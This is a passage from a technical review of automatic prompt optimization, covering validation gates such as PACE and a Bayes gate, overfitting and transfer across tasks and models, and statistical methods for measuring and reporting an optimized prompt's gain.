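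The rules looked better when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with new validation questions for each one. With 16 questions, greedy selection lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayes gate raised it by 0.28. The gate did better mainly because it accepted only 8% of candidates, compared with 44% for greedy selection. Under both rules, about three in five accepted candidates were harmful.

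This advantage probably disappears in whole runs because lock-in already works like a higher threshold once the loop reuses its questions. An additional threshold may then block more good edits than bad ones. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not isolate it.

The Bayes gate also has a practical drawback. Hu and Tang estimated its settings by scoring pilot candidates on 600 labeled questions, which a developer could instead use as a larger validation set. Settings estimated with another model on the same task still helped in the replayed decisions. Settings from another task protected against the losses from greedy acceptance but did no better than McNemar's test.

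### PACE and its guarantee

ZayxShawn proposed a different test, PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation). It works like a series of bets on the questions that either the candidate or the current prompt gets right, but not both. The program starts with an imaginary $1 and bets half of its money on the candidate each time. The money grows by half if the candidate is right and shrinks by half if the current prompt is right. The program accepts the candidate as soon as the money reaches $20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

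Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while 1.5⁷ is only 17.1. After one loss, the candidate needs ten wins in total.

If the candidate is no better than the current prompt, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the expected amount of money never rises above $1. Ville's inequality then caps the chance of ever reaching $20 at 1 in 20. This limit holds even though the program checks after every question and can stop at any time. An ordinary significance test loses its 5% guarantee if the program keeps checking and stops at the first favorable result.

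The guarantee covers each candidate separately, not a whole run. If an optimizer tests 100 useless candidates, it may still accept up to five of them on average.

ZayxShawn tested PACE by adding a harmful instruction to the starting prompt for GSM8K, so removing it would bring a large, known gain. Other proposed edits made little difference or did harm. The loop used 40 validation problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted edit had helped.

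With the 1.5B model, greedy acceptance made 3.4 edits per run, and 42% of them brought no improvement. PACE accepted only the useful edit in all five runs. Both rules raised accuracy by about 57 points, but PACE used 18% fewer rollouts because it could stop early. With a 3B model, PACE raised accuracy by 74 points and greedy acceptance raised it by 54. However, the results of greedy acceptance varied so much between seeds that the average difference could be due to chance.

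A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE in these experiments, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from requiring strong evidence, not from the betting. Unlike the simpler test, PACE can stop early without losing its guarantee.

The useful edit was also unusually easy to detect, because 57 or 74 points were available and eight wins without a loss on 40 problems amount to a gain of only 20. When ZayxShawn used a milder harmful instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. Many useful edits are smaller. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on TREC, the first rewrite raised accuracy by only about 5 points on average, a gain that PACE would often miss on a small set.

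Hu and Tang also point out that the guarantee applies to one fixed candidate tested on fresh questions. Their loop breaks both conditions, because it picks the best of four candidates before testing and reuses the same questions in every round. If four useless candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. ZayxShawn's loop proposes only one edit per round, so it avoids the problem of choosing among candidates, but it does reuse the questions. ZayxShawn relies on experiments rather than the theorem to show that PACE still works.

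Hu and Tang's trial of nine versions did not include PACE, but their replay of single decisions did. With 16 questions, PACE gained 0.02 points per decision, because it accepted almost nothing, while greedy acceptance lost 0.47. With 128 questions, PACE gained 0.43 and greedy acceptance gained 0.50. Hu and Tang also ran whole loops with a similar betting test that adjusts the size of its bets, using 64 questions and three seeds. On TREC, this test gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model and 5.9 with the 7B model, while greedy acceptance gained 17.8 and 15.4. On Banking77 with the 1.5B model, it made no changes, while greedy acceptance lost 3.6 points.

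Strict tests are therefore most useful when the prompt is already good or most edits do harm. They hold the optimizer back most when there are many modest improvements to find.

### Does validation keep out bad prompts or find good ones?

Validation can help by rejecting rewrites that make the prompt worse, and by letting the optimizer write several versions and keep the best. Melcer and colleagues tried to separate these effects with an optimizer based on textual gradients, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both the task model and the reflector.

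The main experiments used GPQA and two sets of harder reasoning problems, Multistep Arithmetic and Web of Lies. In Web of Lies, the model has to work out which characters are telling the truth. Each run had 30 training questions and ten rounds. The validated version wrote three candidate prompts per round and scored them on 50 other questions, while the naive version wrote one new prompt per round and always kept it.

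Validation did not significantly improve accuracy in any of these comparisons. But with only five validated runs for each setting, a single test had an 18% chance of detecting even a large effect, so this result does not show that validation is useless. Validation did help on Web of Lies when another language model evaluated the answers for the reflector.

They repeated that case with 40 naive runs and 15 validated runs for each number of candidates from one to five. With five candidates per round, validation was clearly better than the naive version. With one candidate, where validation can only reject bad rewrites, it made no significant improvement. Accuracy also tended to rise with the number of candidates. In this setting, the benefit seems to come mainly from finding better prompts rather than rejecting bad ones.

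This may not be true for weaker reflectors. In Hu and Tang's loops, most rewrites after the first round lowered accuracy, often by a lot, so keeping every rewrite would probably reduce accuracy substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have written fewer harmful prompts. No experiment has compared the two effects across reflectors of different strength.

Validation also cannot detect a false rule that raises accuracy on the validation questions. One of the best Web of Lies prompts told the task model that the puzzles always have definite answers. In fact, "unknown" is sometimes correct, but the task model gave that answer too often, so the false rule raised accuracy. The rule came from the evaluating model, which had wrongly claimed that a puzzle had a definite solution. Such a rule improves scores on both validation and test questions from the same source.

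Other experiments by Melcer and colleagues suggest that their reflector learned little from individual answers. Replacing the correct answers in the training feedback with wrong ones did not significantly lower test accuracy. A language model asked to improve the prompt without seeing any data raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Writing the new prompt in one step usually worked about as well as using the chain of criticisms in textual gradients. Melcer and colleagues conclude that the edits mostly helped with format and general strategy, which makes memorization less likely.

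### Choosing which prompts to develop

Validation scores can also determine which prompts the optimizer revises next. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's Pareto selection with beam search and with greedy selection, which always revises the prompt with the best average score.

With Qwen3 8B as the task model, Pareto selection raised the average test score on HotpotQA, HoVer, IFBench and PUPA by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for greedy selection and 5.11 for beam search. This is good evidence that keeping prompts with different strengths helps the search. The result also fits Melcer and colleagues' finding that more candidates lead to better prompts, although the two experiments increase variety in different ways.

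These are test scores, so they show that the final prompts are better but not that the validation scores are more accurate. Pareto selection could even inflate validation scores more, because a few lucky answers can keep a prompt on the frontier. A developer can use Pareto selection to search for better prompts but still needs other data to measure the gain.

### Spending fewer rollouts on validation

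An optimizer can save rollouts by testing only the most promising candidates on every validation question. Successive halving starts with a few questions, then repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates and doubles the number of questions for the rest. With 16 prompts, it might use 10 questions for all 16, 20 for the best eight, 40 for the best four and 80 for the best two. If the program reuses earlier answers, this takes 400 rollouts, compared with 1,280 for testing every prompt on 80 questions.

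A good prompt can be eliminated because it scores poorly by chance on its first 10 questions. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the process with different numbers of prompts and questions at the start. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) combines Hyperband with a statistical model that predicts a prompt's performance from its text.

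The tests of this method, HbBoPs, covered ten tasks with Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are all old models now. For each task, it chose from 250 prompts with a budget large enough to test 25 of them on the full validation set. The errors are on a scale from 0 for the best prompt in the pool to 1 for the worst.

| Selection method | Test error on this scale |
|---|---|
| 25 random prompts, fully validated | 0.214 |
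| MIPROv2's search, fully validated | 0.198 |
| Successive halving | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | 0.150 |

Dropping weak prompts early led to better final choices for the same number of rollouts. HbBoPs, the more elaborate method, clearly outperformed successive halving when the budget was small. With the full budget, the median difference in test error was close to zero for each model, although HbBoPs still had slightly lower validation error with Claude 3 Haiku.

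The prompts that HbBoPs chose were almost the best available on the validation questions, with an average error of 0.029 on the validation scale, but noticeably further from the best on the test questions, with an average error of 0.150 on the test scale. Searching the same validation scores more thoroughly would therefore gain little, and more validation questions would probably help more.

Zhou and Cheng applied a similar idea to prompts that a reflector writes during the search. The optimizer in *Explore More, Validate Less* first builds a pool of 100 prompts. A new prompt joins the pool if it beats its parent on the three training examples that prompted the revision, and any prompt in the pool can become a parent. The optimizer waits until the pool is complete to score 20 of the prompts on the full validation set, then returns the best.

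In one version, the program validates the starting prompt and 19 randomly chosen others. In the other, a small neural network chooses prompts that it predicts will do well or that differ from those already validated. The table shows average test scores on five benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 41.4 | 19.4 |
| MIPROv2 | 40.9 | 22.6 |
| GEPA, with a budget of 30 full validations | 43.0 | 21.3 |
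| 20 validations, random choice | 45.2 | 22.0 |
| 20 validations, neural network | 45.7 | 22.8 |

Both versions had higher averages than GEPA with fewer full validations. The neural network beat random choice in five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark and lost in the other five, so it is not clear that predicting scores helps. The results also do not show how much of the advantage over GEPA came from postponing validation, because Zhou and Cheng did not match the methods' total budgets and their optimizer also samples failures and chooses parents differently.

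Postponing validation should also make the returned prompt's validation score more accurate, because luck on the validation questions cannot influence later edits. When parents are chosen at random, validation scores determine only which of 20 prompts the program returns, while in GEPA they also affect every choice of parent. The returned prompt's score would still be too high, but the excess would not build up over generations. Zhou and Cheng report only test scores for the returned prompts, so this benefit remains untested.

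### New questions in every round

Drawing new validation questions for each round prevents lock-in, but in Hu and Tang's one small experiment it led to a smaller held-out gain than reusing the same questions. The final score was also nearly as inflated, by 6.0 points compared with 6.9 for reused questions. Of the accepted edits, 39% were harmful with new questions and 25% with reused ones.

The loops with new questions also had fewer valid candidates per round, so the experiment is not strong evidence against using new questions. Ding and colleagues' momentum sampling, which improved TextGrad's test accuracy, also draws new validation questions but averages each prompt's scores over several rounds. Keeping the earlier scores may be what makes new questions useful, but no experiment has tested this separately.

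### Stopping early

Early stopping, which ends training when the validation score no longer improves, is common for neural networks. For prompt optimizers that learn from failures, it is still mostly a recommendation, and no study seems to have directly compared stopping early with finishing the run.

The indirect evidence is mixed. When Melcer and colleagues ran their optimizer for 100 rounds, or ten passes through 30 training questions, accuracy leveled off quickly with no sign of overfitting, so stopping early would have saved compute but not improved the prompt. In Hu and Tang's runs, one round was enough for Qwen3.5-4B, but the Qwen2.5 models got only 38% to 54% of their TREC gain in the first round.

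With 16 validation questions, GEPA's held-out gain on TREC was 17.5 points after 1,000 rollouts and 18.5 after 2,250. A developer could have stopped at 1,000 and lost only one point, but the validation score would not have been a reliable guide to when to stop, because it can keep rising as the search finds prompts that happen to do well on the validation questions. A stopping rule therefore needs scores from questions that the search has not used.

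### A second set for the final choice

A developer can also let the optimizer search with one validation set and then use another to choose among the best few prompts. Luck on the first set then gives a prompt no advantage in the final choice.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 agents judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and an optimizer similar to GEPA revised their prompts. Two of the resulting sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, one got 71 right and the other 61, while the starting prompts got 64. Selecting by development score could not have separated the likely improvement from the possible loss.

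Ji recommends selecting on validation data and reserving a separate held-out set, but did not test whether a second selection set leads to better choices. The held-out results are also uncertain, because the starting prompts' accuracy varied by about 3 points between repeated runs and the best result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing seven alternatives.

Hu and Tang's GEPA runs suggest that choosing the final prompt on a second held-out set could improve it. In the TREC runs with 16 validation questions, they scored up to 12 prompts from each run on the 600 unseen questions. The best of these was 4.9 points more accurate than the prompt GEPA returned. With 256 validation questions, the difference was 0.2 points, but GEPA had also found far fewer prompts. Some of the 4.9 points must be luck, because the same 600 questions were used to choose the best prompt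 and measure its accuracy, so a separate second set would give a smaller gain.

The second set also has to be large enough. Suppose an optimizer has ten finalists whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, with the same measurement noise as in the earlier example of the winner's curse. The winner on 16 new questions would have a true accuracy about 1.0 point above the finalists' average, and the winner on 256 would be about 2.5 points above it. Even with 256 questions, the winner's score would be about 1.2 points too high on average, because the optimizer chose it for that score. Measuring the gain without this bias still requires a test set that wasn't used to choose the winner.

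## Do the gains survive a change of task or model?

Even a fresh test set usually comes from the same source as the tuning data, so it can't show how the prompt will perform on harder problems, on related tasks or with another task model.

Suppose an optimizer tunes a prompt on puzzles where the task model must work out the order of three objects from clues. The reflector might add an instruction to list every possible order and cross out those that break a clue. Three objects have only six orders, so the instruction works just as well on unseen three-object puzzles. Validation and test scores rise together, and the overstatement is close to zero. But seven objects have 5,040 orders, so the same instruction would probably lower scores on seven-object puzzles.

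Testing on new topics, as with the research agent, or on new output rules, as in IFBench, covers only part of this problem, because the effect of an edit also seems to depend on the type of task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzes about 20,000 records of prompts, questions and results. Edits that made prompts more complex tended to coincide with lower scores on mathematics and multi-step question answering, while edits that asked for ordered steps tended to coincide with higher scores on logic problems. These are only correlations. The effect of an edit can also depend on difficulty. *STEVE* describes instructions that fixed difficult cases but made the prompt less reliable on simpler ones.

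### Distributional overfitting

Fu and colleagues call this problem distributional overfitting. It occurs when optimizing a prompt lowers its error on the training data but widens the gap between that error and its error on a new kind of input.

This definition also covers some useful prompts. If training error falls from 40% to 20% and error on new inputs falls from 60% to 50%, the gap grows from 20 to 30 points, even though the prompt has improved on both. A developer should therefore also check whether the new prompt beats the starting prompt on new inputs.

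Fu and colleagues attribute the problem to prompts that grow longer while their instructions grow narrower, like the rule about tomatoes. They express this as

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

where an instruction's scope, from 0 to 1, is how relevant it is to inputs across the broader task. A 150-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 30, and a 350-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 has one of 210. TextReg never calculates this number, because scope can't be measured directly. It counts tokens and asks a language model whether the latest edit made the instructions narrower.

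In machine learning, regularization means discouraging complexity so that a model is less likely to fit the peculiarities of its training data. TextReg does this in three steps:

1. **Filter the criticism.** A language model sorts each criticism into a general correction, a patch for one case or a matter of style. It keeps only general corrections and removes names and numbers from them. It also reads a list of earlier rules and how often each has come up, because a correction that recurs is more likely to be general.
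2. **Check the last edit.** If the prompt grew by more than 20%, a language model writes advice on shortening it. If the instructions became narrower, the advice is to broaden or remove them.
3. **Rewrite with both.** The reflector receives the filtered criticism and the advice. If they conflict, fixing the task takes priority.

### Does TextReg find better prompts or only make fewer changes?

Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on three tasks: ordering three objects from clues (logical deduction), following three objects through a series of swaps (tracking), and solving arithmetic problems (GSM8K). During tuning, GPT-4o was the reflector and Qwen2.5-7B was the task model. The researchers then tested the prompts on versions of the first two tasks with five and seven objects, and on two other sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. The tests used four other small models, all old now,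 so both the task and the model changed.

The table shows average accuracy over those four models on the object tasks. The optimizers' results are also averaged over four random seeds. REVOLVE is a variant of TextGrad that tracks how answers change between rounds.

| Method | Deduction, 5 objects | Deduction, 7 objects | Tracking, 5 objects | Tracking, 7 objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
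| Fixed "think step by step" prompt | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 53.2 |
| REVOLVE | 51.8 | 46.4 | 62.3 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
| TextGrad with a penalty for length | 54.8 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| TextGrad with extra reflector calls | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

TextGrad's prompts did no better on average than the fixed prompt. An ordinary test on unseen three-object problems, with the model used for tuning, would not have shown this. In that test, TextGrad improved on the starting prompt by 1.2 points in deduction and 5.3 in tracking, while TextReg gained 0.5 and 1.5.

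If TextReg only restrained the search, its prompts should score about the same as the fixed prompt. In deduction they nearly did, scoring about 2 points higher and mostly avoiding TextGrad's losses. In tracking they scored about 12 points higher, so TextReg must have found better instructions there.

On arithmetic, accepting few edits seems to have been enough to limit overfitting. The usual acceptance gate rejected almost every edit on GSM8K, so Fu and colleagues loosened it to allow a drop of up to 1 point in validation accuracy. TextReg's prompts then averaged 87.0% on SVAMP and 95.7% on MultiArith, compared with 84.5% and 93.3% for TextGrad's. With the usual gate, which accepted at most three of 12 edits, TextReg reached 87.2% and 97.1%, and TextGrad reached 86.8% and 96.4%. Most of TextReg's advantage under the looser gate came from TextGrad accepting edits that the usual gate would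 have blocked.

The case for TextReg is also weaker when budgets are similar. A TextReg run used 174 reflector calls, compared with 84 for ordinary TextGrad. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad 180 calls, with eight rewrites per round and a language model to choose among them, TextReg's average lead shrank from 7.0 points to 2.3. The remaining lead could be partly chance, because they report no spread between seeds and REVOLVE's average fell by 1.8 points when it received the same extra calls.

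Removing any of the three steps lowered accuracy on the harder object tasks for all four models. Removing the second step raised accuracy on the original tasks from 88.8% to 90.1%, a trade-off one would expect from regularization. Removing the first step, which filters the criticism, lowered it from 88.8% to 85.8%, so filtering seems to improve the edits in general, not only their transfer. Short prompts alone do not explain the results, because REVOLVE's final prompts averaged 131 tokens and TextReg's averaged 160, but REVOLVE did worse on seven objects.

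### DLPO's borrowed techniques

*DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had earlier adapted seven techniques from neural network training to TextGrad. It used GPT-4o as the reflector and GPT-4o-mini as the task model.

| Technique | What it changes | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Limits how many sentences the reflector may add, delete or change per round | Better and steadier validation accuracy, in combination with dropout |
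| Dropout | Keeps randomly chosen sentences unchanged for one round | Tested only together with the learning rate |
| Simulated annealing | Sometimes accepts a prompt with lower training accuracy, but less often as the search goes on | Better and steadier validation accuracy on object counting |
| Learning rate decay | Lowers the limit on changes by one each round | Fewer rounds to reach good validation accuracy |
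| Momentum | Shows the reflector its last three rounds of criticism | Fewer rounds |
| Contrastive learning | Shows the reflector better and worse earlier prompts | Fewer rounds |
| Regularization | Asks for simpler sentences and the removal of useless ones | Higher test accuracy |

Only regularization has a separate test result. In a test with six seeds and prompts tuned on GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.0% on GSM8K, from 55.0% to 55.9% on the harder problems of BigGSM, from 67.9% to 70.5% on competition mathematics, and from 81.0% to 87.2% on object counting. Good regularization should produce this pattern of larger gains on less similar tasks. But in similar runs without it, accuracy on object counting had a standard deviation of about 13 points between seeds, so even the 6.2-point gain could be chance.

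The sentence limit and dropout have no separate test results, and Peng and colleagues left both out of their final recipe. That recipe uses the decaying limit, but while the limit is above ten sentences, the reflector is told to make bold changes instead. On BigGSM, the limit started at 60, so the reflector was told to make large edits for the first 50 of about 67 rounds. The recipe's results are therefore not evidence that small edits transfer better.

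The full recipe transferred more consistently than TextGrad. Prompts it tuned on object counting scored 56.7% on BigGSM, compared with 44.8% for TextGrad's. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 points for the full recipe and 13.6 for TextGrad. The two were about equal on competition mathematics.

TextGrad may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. It reached only 63.8% on the counting task itself, far below the 91.9% its developers reported with a weaker task model and a validation gate. Peng and colleagues probably ran it without the gate, while DLPO scored each new prompt on the training set and could reject the worse ones. The extra rollouts used for this scoring could explain much of the difference. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DLPO averaged 57.9% on the harder object tasks, the same as TextGrad with extra reflector calls.

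### SkillOpt's limits on edits

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) also limits the size of each change. Its reflector reads failures and successes in separate groups of eight and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. It then merges the proposals, ranks them and applies only the best, at most four per step at the start and two by the end.

The instructions for analyzing failures tell the reflector to look for patterns that several failures share and not to "hardcode task-specific values". The ranking step also favors general principles over rules about particular entities. After validation, the final skills contained only one to four accepted rounds of edits. The published examples of learned rules do not name any question or file.

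It is not clear how much these rules help. Without the limit, test accuracy fell from 87.1% to 84.6% on a question-answering task, from 77.5% to 75.7% on spreadsheets and from 61.3% to 57.3% on mathematics. But in another experiment, accuracy on mathematics was 56.5% with the same default limit of four, lower than the 57.3% without a limit, and 65.3% with a limit of 16. Yang, Gong and colleagues did not test the optimizer without its ban on hardcoded values.

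General wording is no guarantee either. In Giummarra and colleagues' SkillOpt run with DeepSeek, the harmful edit about qualifiers named no particular example.

Some evidence suggests that gains transfer to a related task. A skill tuned on OlympiadBench raised accuracy on Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems, by 3.7 points with GPT-5.4 and by 1.8 and 1.3 points with its two smaller versions. The baseline used no skill, so the results don't show whether the limits on edits made the skill transfer better.

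### GEPA's prompts on another model

Agrawal and colleagues tested transfer between models by taking the prompts that GEPA optimized with Qwen3 8B and using them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows their gains over the starting prompts, in points, alongside the gains from running GEPA directly on GPT-4.1 mini.

| Benchmark | Prompts from Qwen3 8B | Prompts from GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
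| HotpotQA | 27.67 | 31.00 |
| IFBench | 2.04 | 4.93 |
| HoVer | 8.34 | 5.34 |
| PUPA | 11.48 | 15.90 |
| AIME | 3.34 | 10.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1.11 | 5.93 |
| Average | 9.00 | 12.19 |

The transferred prompts kept about three quarters of the average gain and beat the prompts that MIPROv2 and TextGrad had optimized directly for GPT-4.1 mini. HotpotQA accounts for half of the total gain. Without it, the average gains are 5.3 and 8.4 points.

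Other studies have found less reliable transfer. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving prompts between models raised average accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average on a test of whether one statement follows from another. *APO-DD* (2026) reports that some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B to separate overlapping conversations did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B. A developer who changes the task model should therefore test the prompt again.

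Even reliable transfer between models would not show that a prompt works on other tasks, because a rule that fits the quirks of one benchmark can help any model on that benchmark. For example, Yang, Gong and colleagues tuned SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill in one coding agent, Codex, and it raised accuracy from 22.1% to 81.8% in another, Claude Code. Part of what carried over appears to be a rule to write calculated values into cells instead of formulas, because the benchmark's grader reads the values. That rule would not suit someone who needs the formulas so that the spreadsheet updates itself.

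*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* reports that prompts tuned on three other models beat a TextGrad prompt tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B. The paper treats this as evidence against overfitting to the dataset, but the benchmarks stayed the same, so the result is evidence only against overfitting to a particular model.

Fu and colleagues changed the task and the model together in their main results, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In a smaller test on seven-object tracking, they tuned and tested the prompts on the same model. With Llama 3 8B, TextReg led TextGrad by 3.2 points, compared with 10.3 when the prompts came from Qwen2.5-7B. With Phi-3.5-mini, it led by 1.7 points, whereas it had trailed by 0.6 with the prompts from Qwen. For Llama, much of TextReg's apparent advantage on the harder task may therefore have come from better transfer between models.

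## How should the gain of an optimized prompt be measured and reported?

An optimized prompt's measured gain is only an estimate, even on a test set that the search didn't use. Its precision depends mainly on the number of test questions.

### How many test questions are enough?

For each question, subtract the starting prompt's score from the new prompt's. The result is 1 if the new prompt fixes the answer, −1 if it breaks it, and 0 if nothing changes. The gain g is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

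√(v/n), where v = q − g²

Here n is the number of test questions, and q is the fraction of answers that changed between right and wrong. In Hu and Tang's runs, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2. With a value of 0.1, the errors in percentage points are:

| Test questions | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.8 | ±11.3 |
| 64 | 4.0 | ±7.7 |
| 200 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 444 | 1.5 | ±2.9 |
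| 600 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |

Suppose that on a 30-question test the new prompt fixes three answers and breaks one. The gain is 2/30, or 6.7 points. Because four of the 30 answers changed, the variance of the per-question change is 4/30 − (2/30)² = 0.129, and the standard error of the gain is √(0.129/30), or 6.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 20 points, so the new prompt could be much better or somewhat worse than the old one. Even a prompt that breaks no answers must fix at least six for the gain to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of doing so on 30 questions, it would need a true gain of about 25 points.

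Both prompts should answer the same questions. If each had its own set and both were about 70% accurate, the variance would be 0.42 instead of 0.1, and each prompt would need about four times as many questions for the same precision.

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent that optimized prompts chose one it had never validated. This prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The difference is four answers, or about one standard error if v is 0.1 and the examples are 150 separate questions. That is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the agent's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than validation scores alone. Repeated attempts at one problem, or several questions about one document, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

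### A small audit after the search

Hu and Tang tested whether a few unused questions are enough to correct the gain an optimizer reports. After 19 rounds of their loop, they scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on an audit set of 16 to 128 questions that the loop had never used. They compared the gain on this set with the gain on 300 other unseen questions. The table shows the average bias and the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points.

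| Source of the reported gain | Extra rollouts | Bias, 16 validation questions | Typical error, 16 validation questions | Typical error, 256 validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation scores | 0 | 10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Validation scores, shrunk to allow for luck | 0 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
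| Audit on 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

In the runs with 16 validation questions, the 64-question audit removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It took 128 rollouts, a tenth of the number the loop had used to score candidates. However, the true gain averaged only 6.2 points, so one audit often could not show whether a particular prompt had improved. The 5.7-point error is larger than the 4.0 points in the previous table, probably because 19 rounds of edits had changed more of the answers and because the 300-question reference also has some error.

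With 256 validation questions, the loop's own validation scores were closer to the true scores than the 64-question audit's were, so a small audit is most useful when the validation set is also small. The validation scores were still 1.8 points too high on average, which matters when comparing many prompts or studies because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

Shrinking each accepted edit's lead by the loop's own estimate of h² requires nothing extra. This nearly removed the bias across all runs combined, but it corrected too much on TREC and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, and the average error on a single task reached 8.5 points.

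Hu and Tang recommend that studies report a held-out score and its standard error next to the validation score. They estimate that detecting gains of a few points on their tasks would take a few hundred questions.

### When a test set becomes a selection set

A test is unbiased only if its result does not influence which prompt the developer keeps. Suppose a developer runs an optimizer with ten settings, tests all ten prompts on the same 100 questions and keeps the best. The test set has then become a validation set. If the ten prompts are equally good and differ as much as those in the earlier example of the winner's curse, the winner's test score will be about 3.4 points too high on average.

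The same thing happens more slowly if the developer tests one prompt a week and keeps adjusting the optimizer until the score rises. Reading the failed test questions is even worse, because it turns the test set into a feedback set.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang et al.) simulates how picking the highest-scoring candidate can distort a comparison between two systems. Every candidate in both systems had the same true accuracy, but one system chose the best of three candidates and the other the best of 50, on the same 500 questions. The winner's score was 1.5 points too high for the smaller search and 4.0 points too high for the larger one. The system with the larger search appeared better in 94% of trials.

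### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 allow repeated use of held-out data by limiting what each use reveals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout. Applied to prompts, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a prompt and its score on the tuning data.
2. The program calculates the prompt's score on the held-out data and checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, which includes some random noise.
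3. If they are close, the program simply returns the tuning score.
4. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added. It does this only a fixed number of times before the held-out set has to be replaced.

With a threshold of about 4 points, the answer would be 80% for a prompt that scored 80% in tuning and 78% on the held-out data, and near 79% for a prompt that scored 88% and 79%. The noise makes it hard to tell how any single held-out question affected the answer.

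Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It shows a new score only if a submission beats the best score so far by at least a fixed step, and it rounds that score to the nearest step. If the best score is 76% and the step is 2 points, a prompt that scores 77% leaves the displayed score at 76%, while one that scores 78.6% raises it to 78%. The developer therefore doesn't see small improvements that are due to luck and can't build on them.

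Both methods keep reported scores accurate, but neither is designed to find better prompts. They work best with large held-out sets. With 100 questions, the standard error of a gain is about 3 points, so the threshold or step would have to be several points and would hide many real improvements. GEPA could not choose parents this way because it needs every candidate's score on every validation example. The methods would suit a large test set that a team uses repeatedly over several months.

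Hu and Tang cite both methods but do not test them, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried either one on a prompt optimizer. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes more recent safeguards for self-improving systems, including sealed audits and error budgets that cover a whole run. A simple error budget splits the accepted risk of a false positive among all planned tests. A developer who accepts a 5% risk overall and plans to test five prompts would require significance at the 1% level for each.

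### What SIREN estimates

Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation) for reporting results after a search has produced several finalists. It uses new questions both to weigh the finalists against each other and to estimate their accuracy, but never uses the same question for both purposes within one split:

1. Finish the search and fix the list of finalists.
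2. Randomly divide a separate pool of questions into two halves.
3. Score the finalists on one half and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
4. Measure each finalist's accuracy on the other half and calculate the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten random splits and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times. This accounts for noise in the accuracies and in the weights.

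In the main experiments, the search used 100 questions and left six or ten finalists. SIREN then used 1,101 law questions or 1,251 mathematics questions.

The estimate applies to a developer who picks a finalist at random using these nearly equal weights, so a developer who plans to use the best-scoring finalist needs a different estimate.

SIREN's guarantee assumes a large pool of independent questions that the search never used, a fixed list of finalists, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. A rule that always picks the top scorer violates the last assumption. When Zhang and colleagues simulated that rule, its 95% intervals contained the correct value only 89.8% of the time in the worst cases, when two finalists were nearly equal. SIREN's intervals contained it 93.9% to 95.9% of the time in the main simulations. With ten finalists, they were about ±6.5 points on 100 questions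 and ±2.7 on 500. They do not include variation from running the search again.

SIREN's advantage over naive reporting depends on how the two are compared. In the simulation with equally good systems, SIREN's intervals always overlapped, so it produced no false winners. But the naive method used only the two scores, and it might also have produced fewer false winners if it had required intervals that did not overlap.

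On the real law and mathematics questions, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the value it was meant to predict on new data. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's own score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. With over 1,000 new questions and at most ten finalists, reporting the winner's own score caused little error. SIREN should matter more when there are many finalists or few questions.

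### How much changes when the prompt stays the same?

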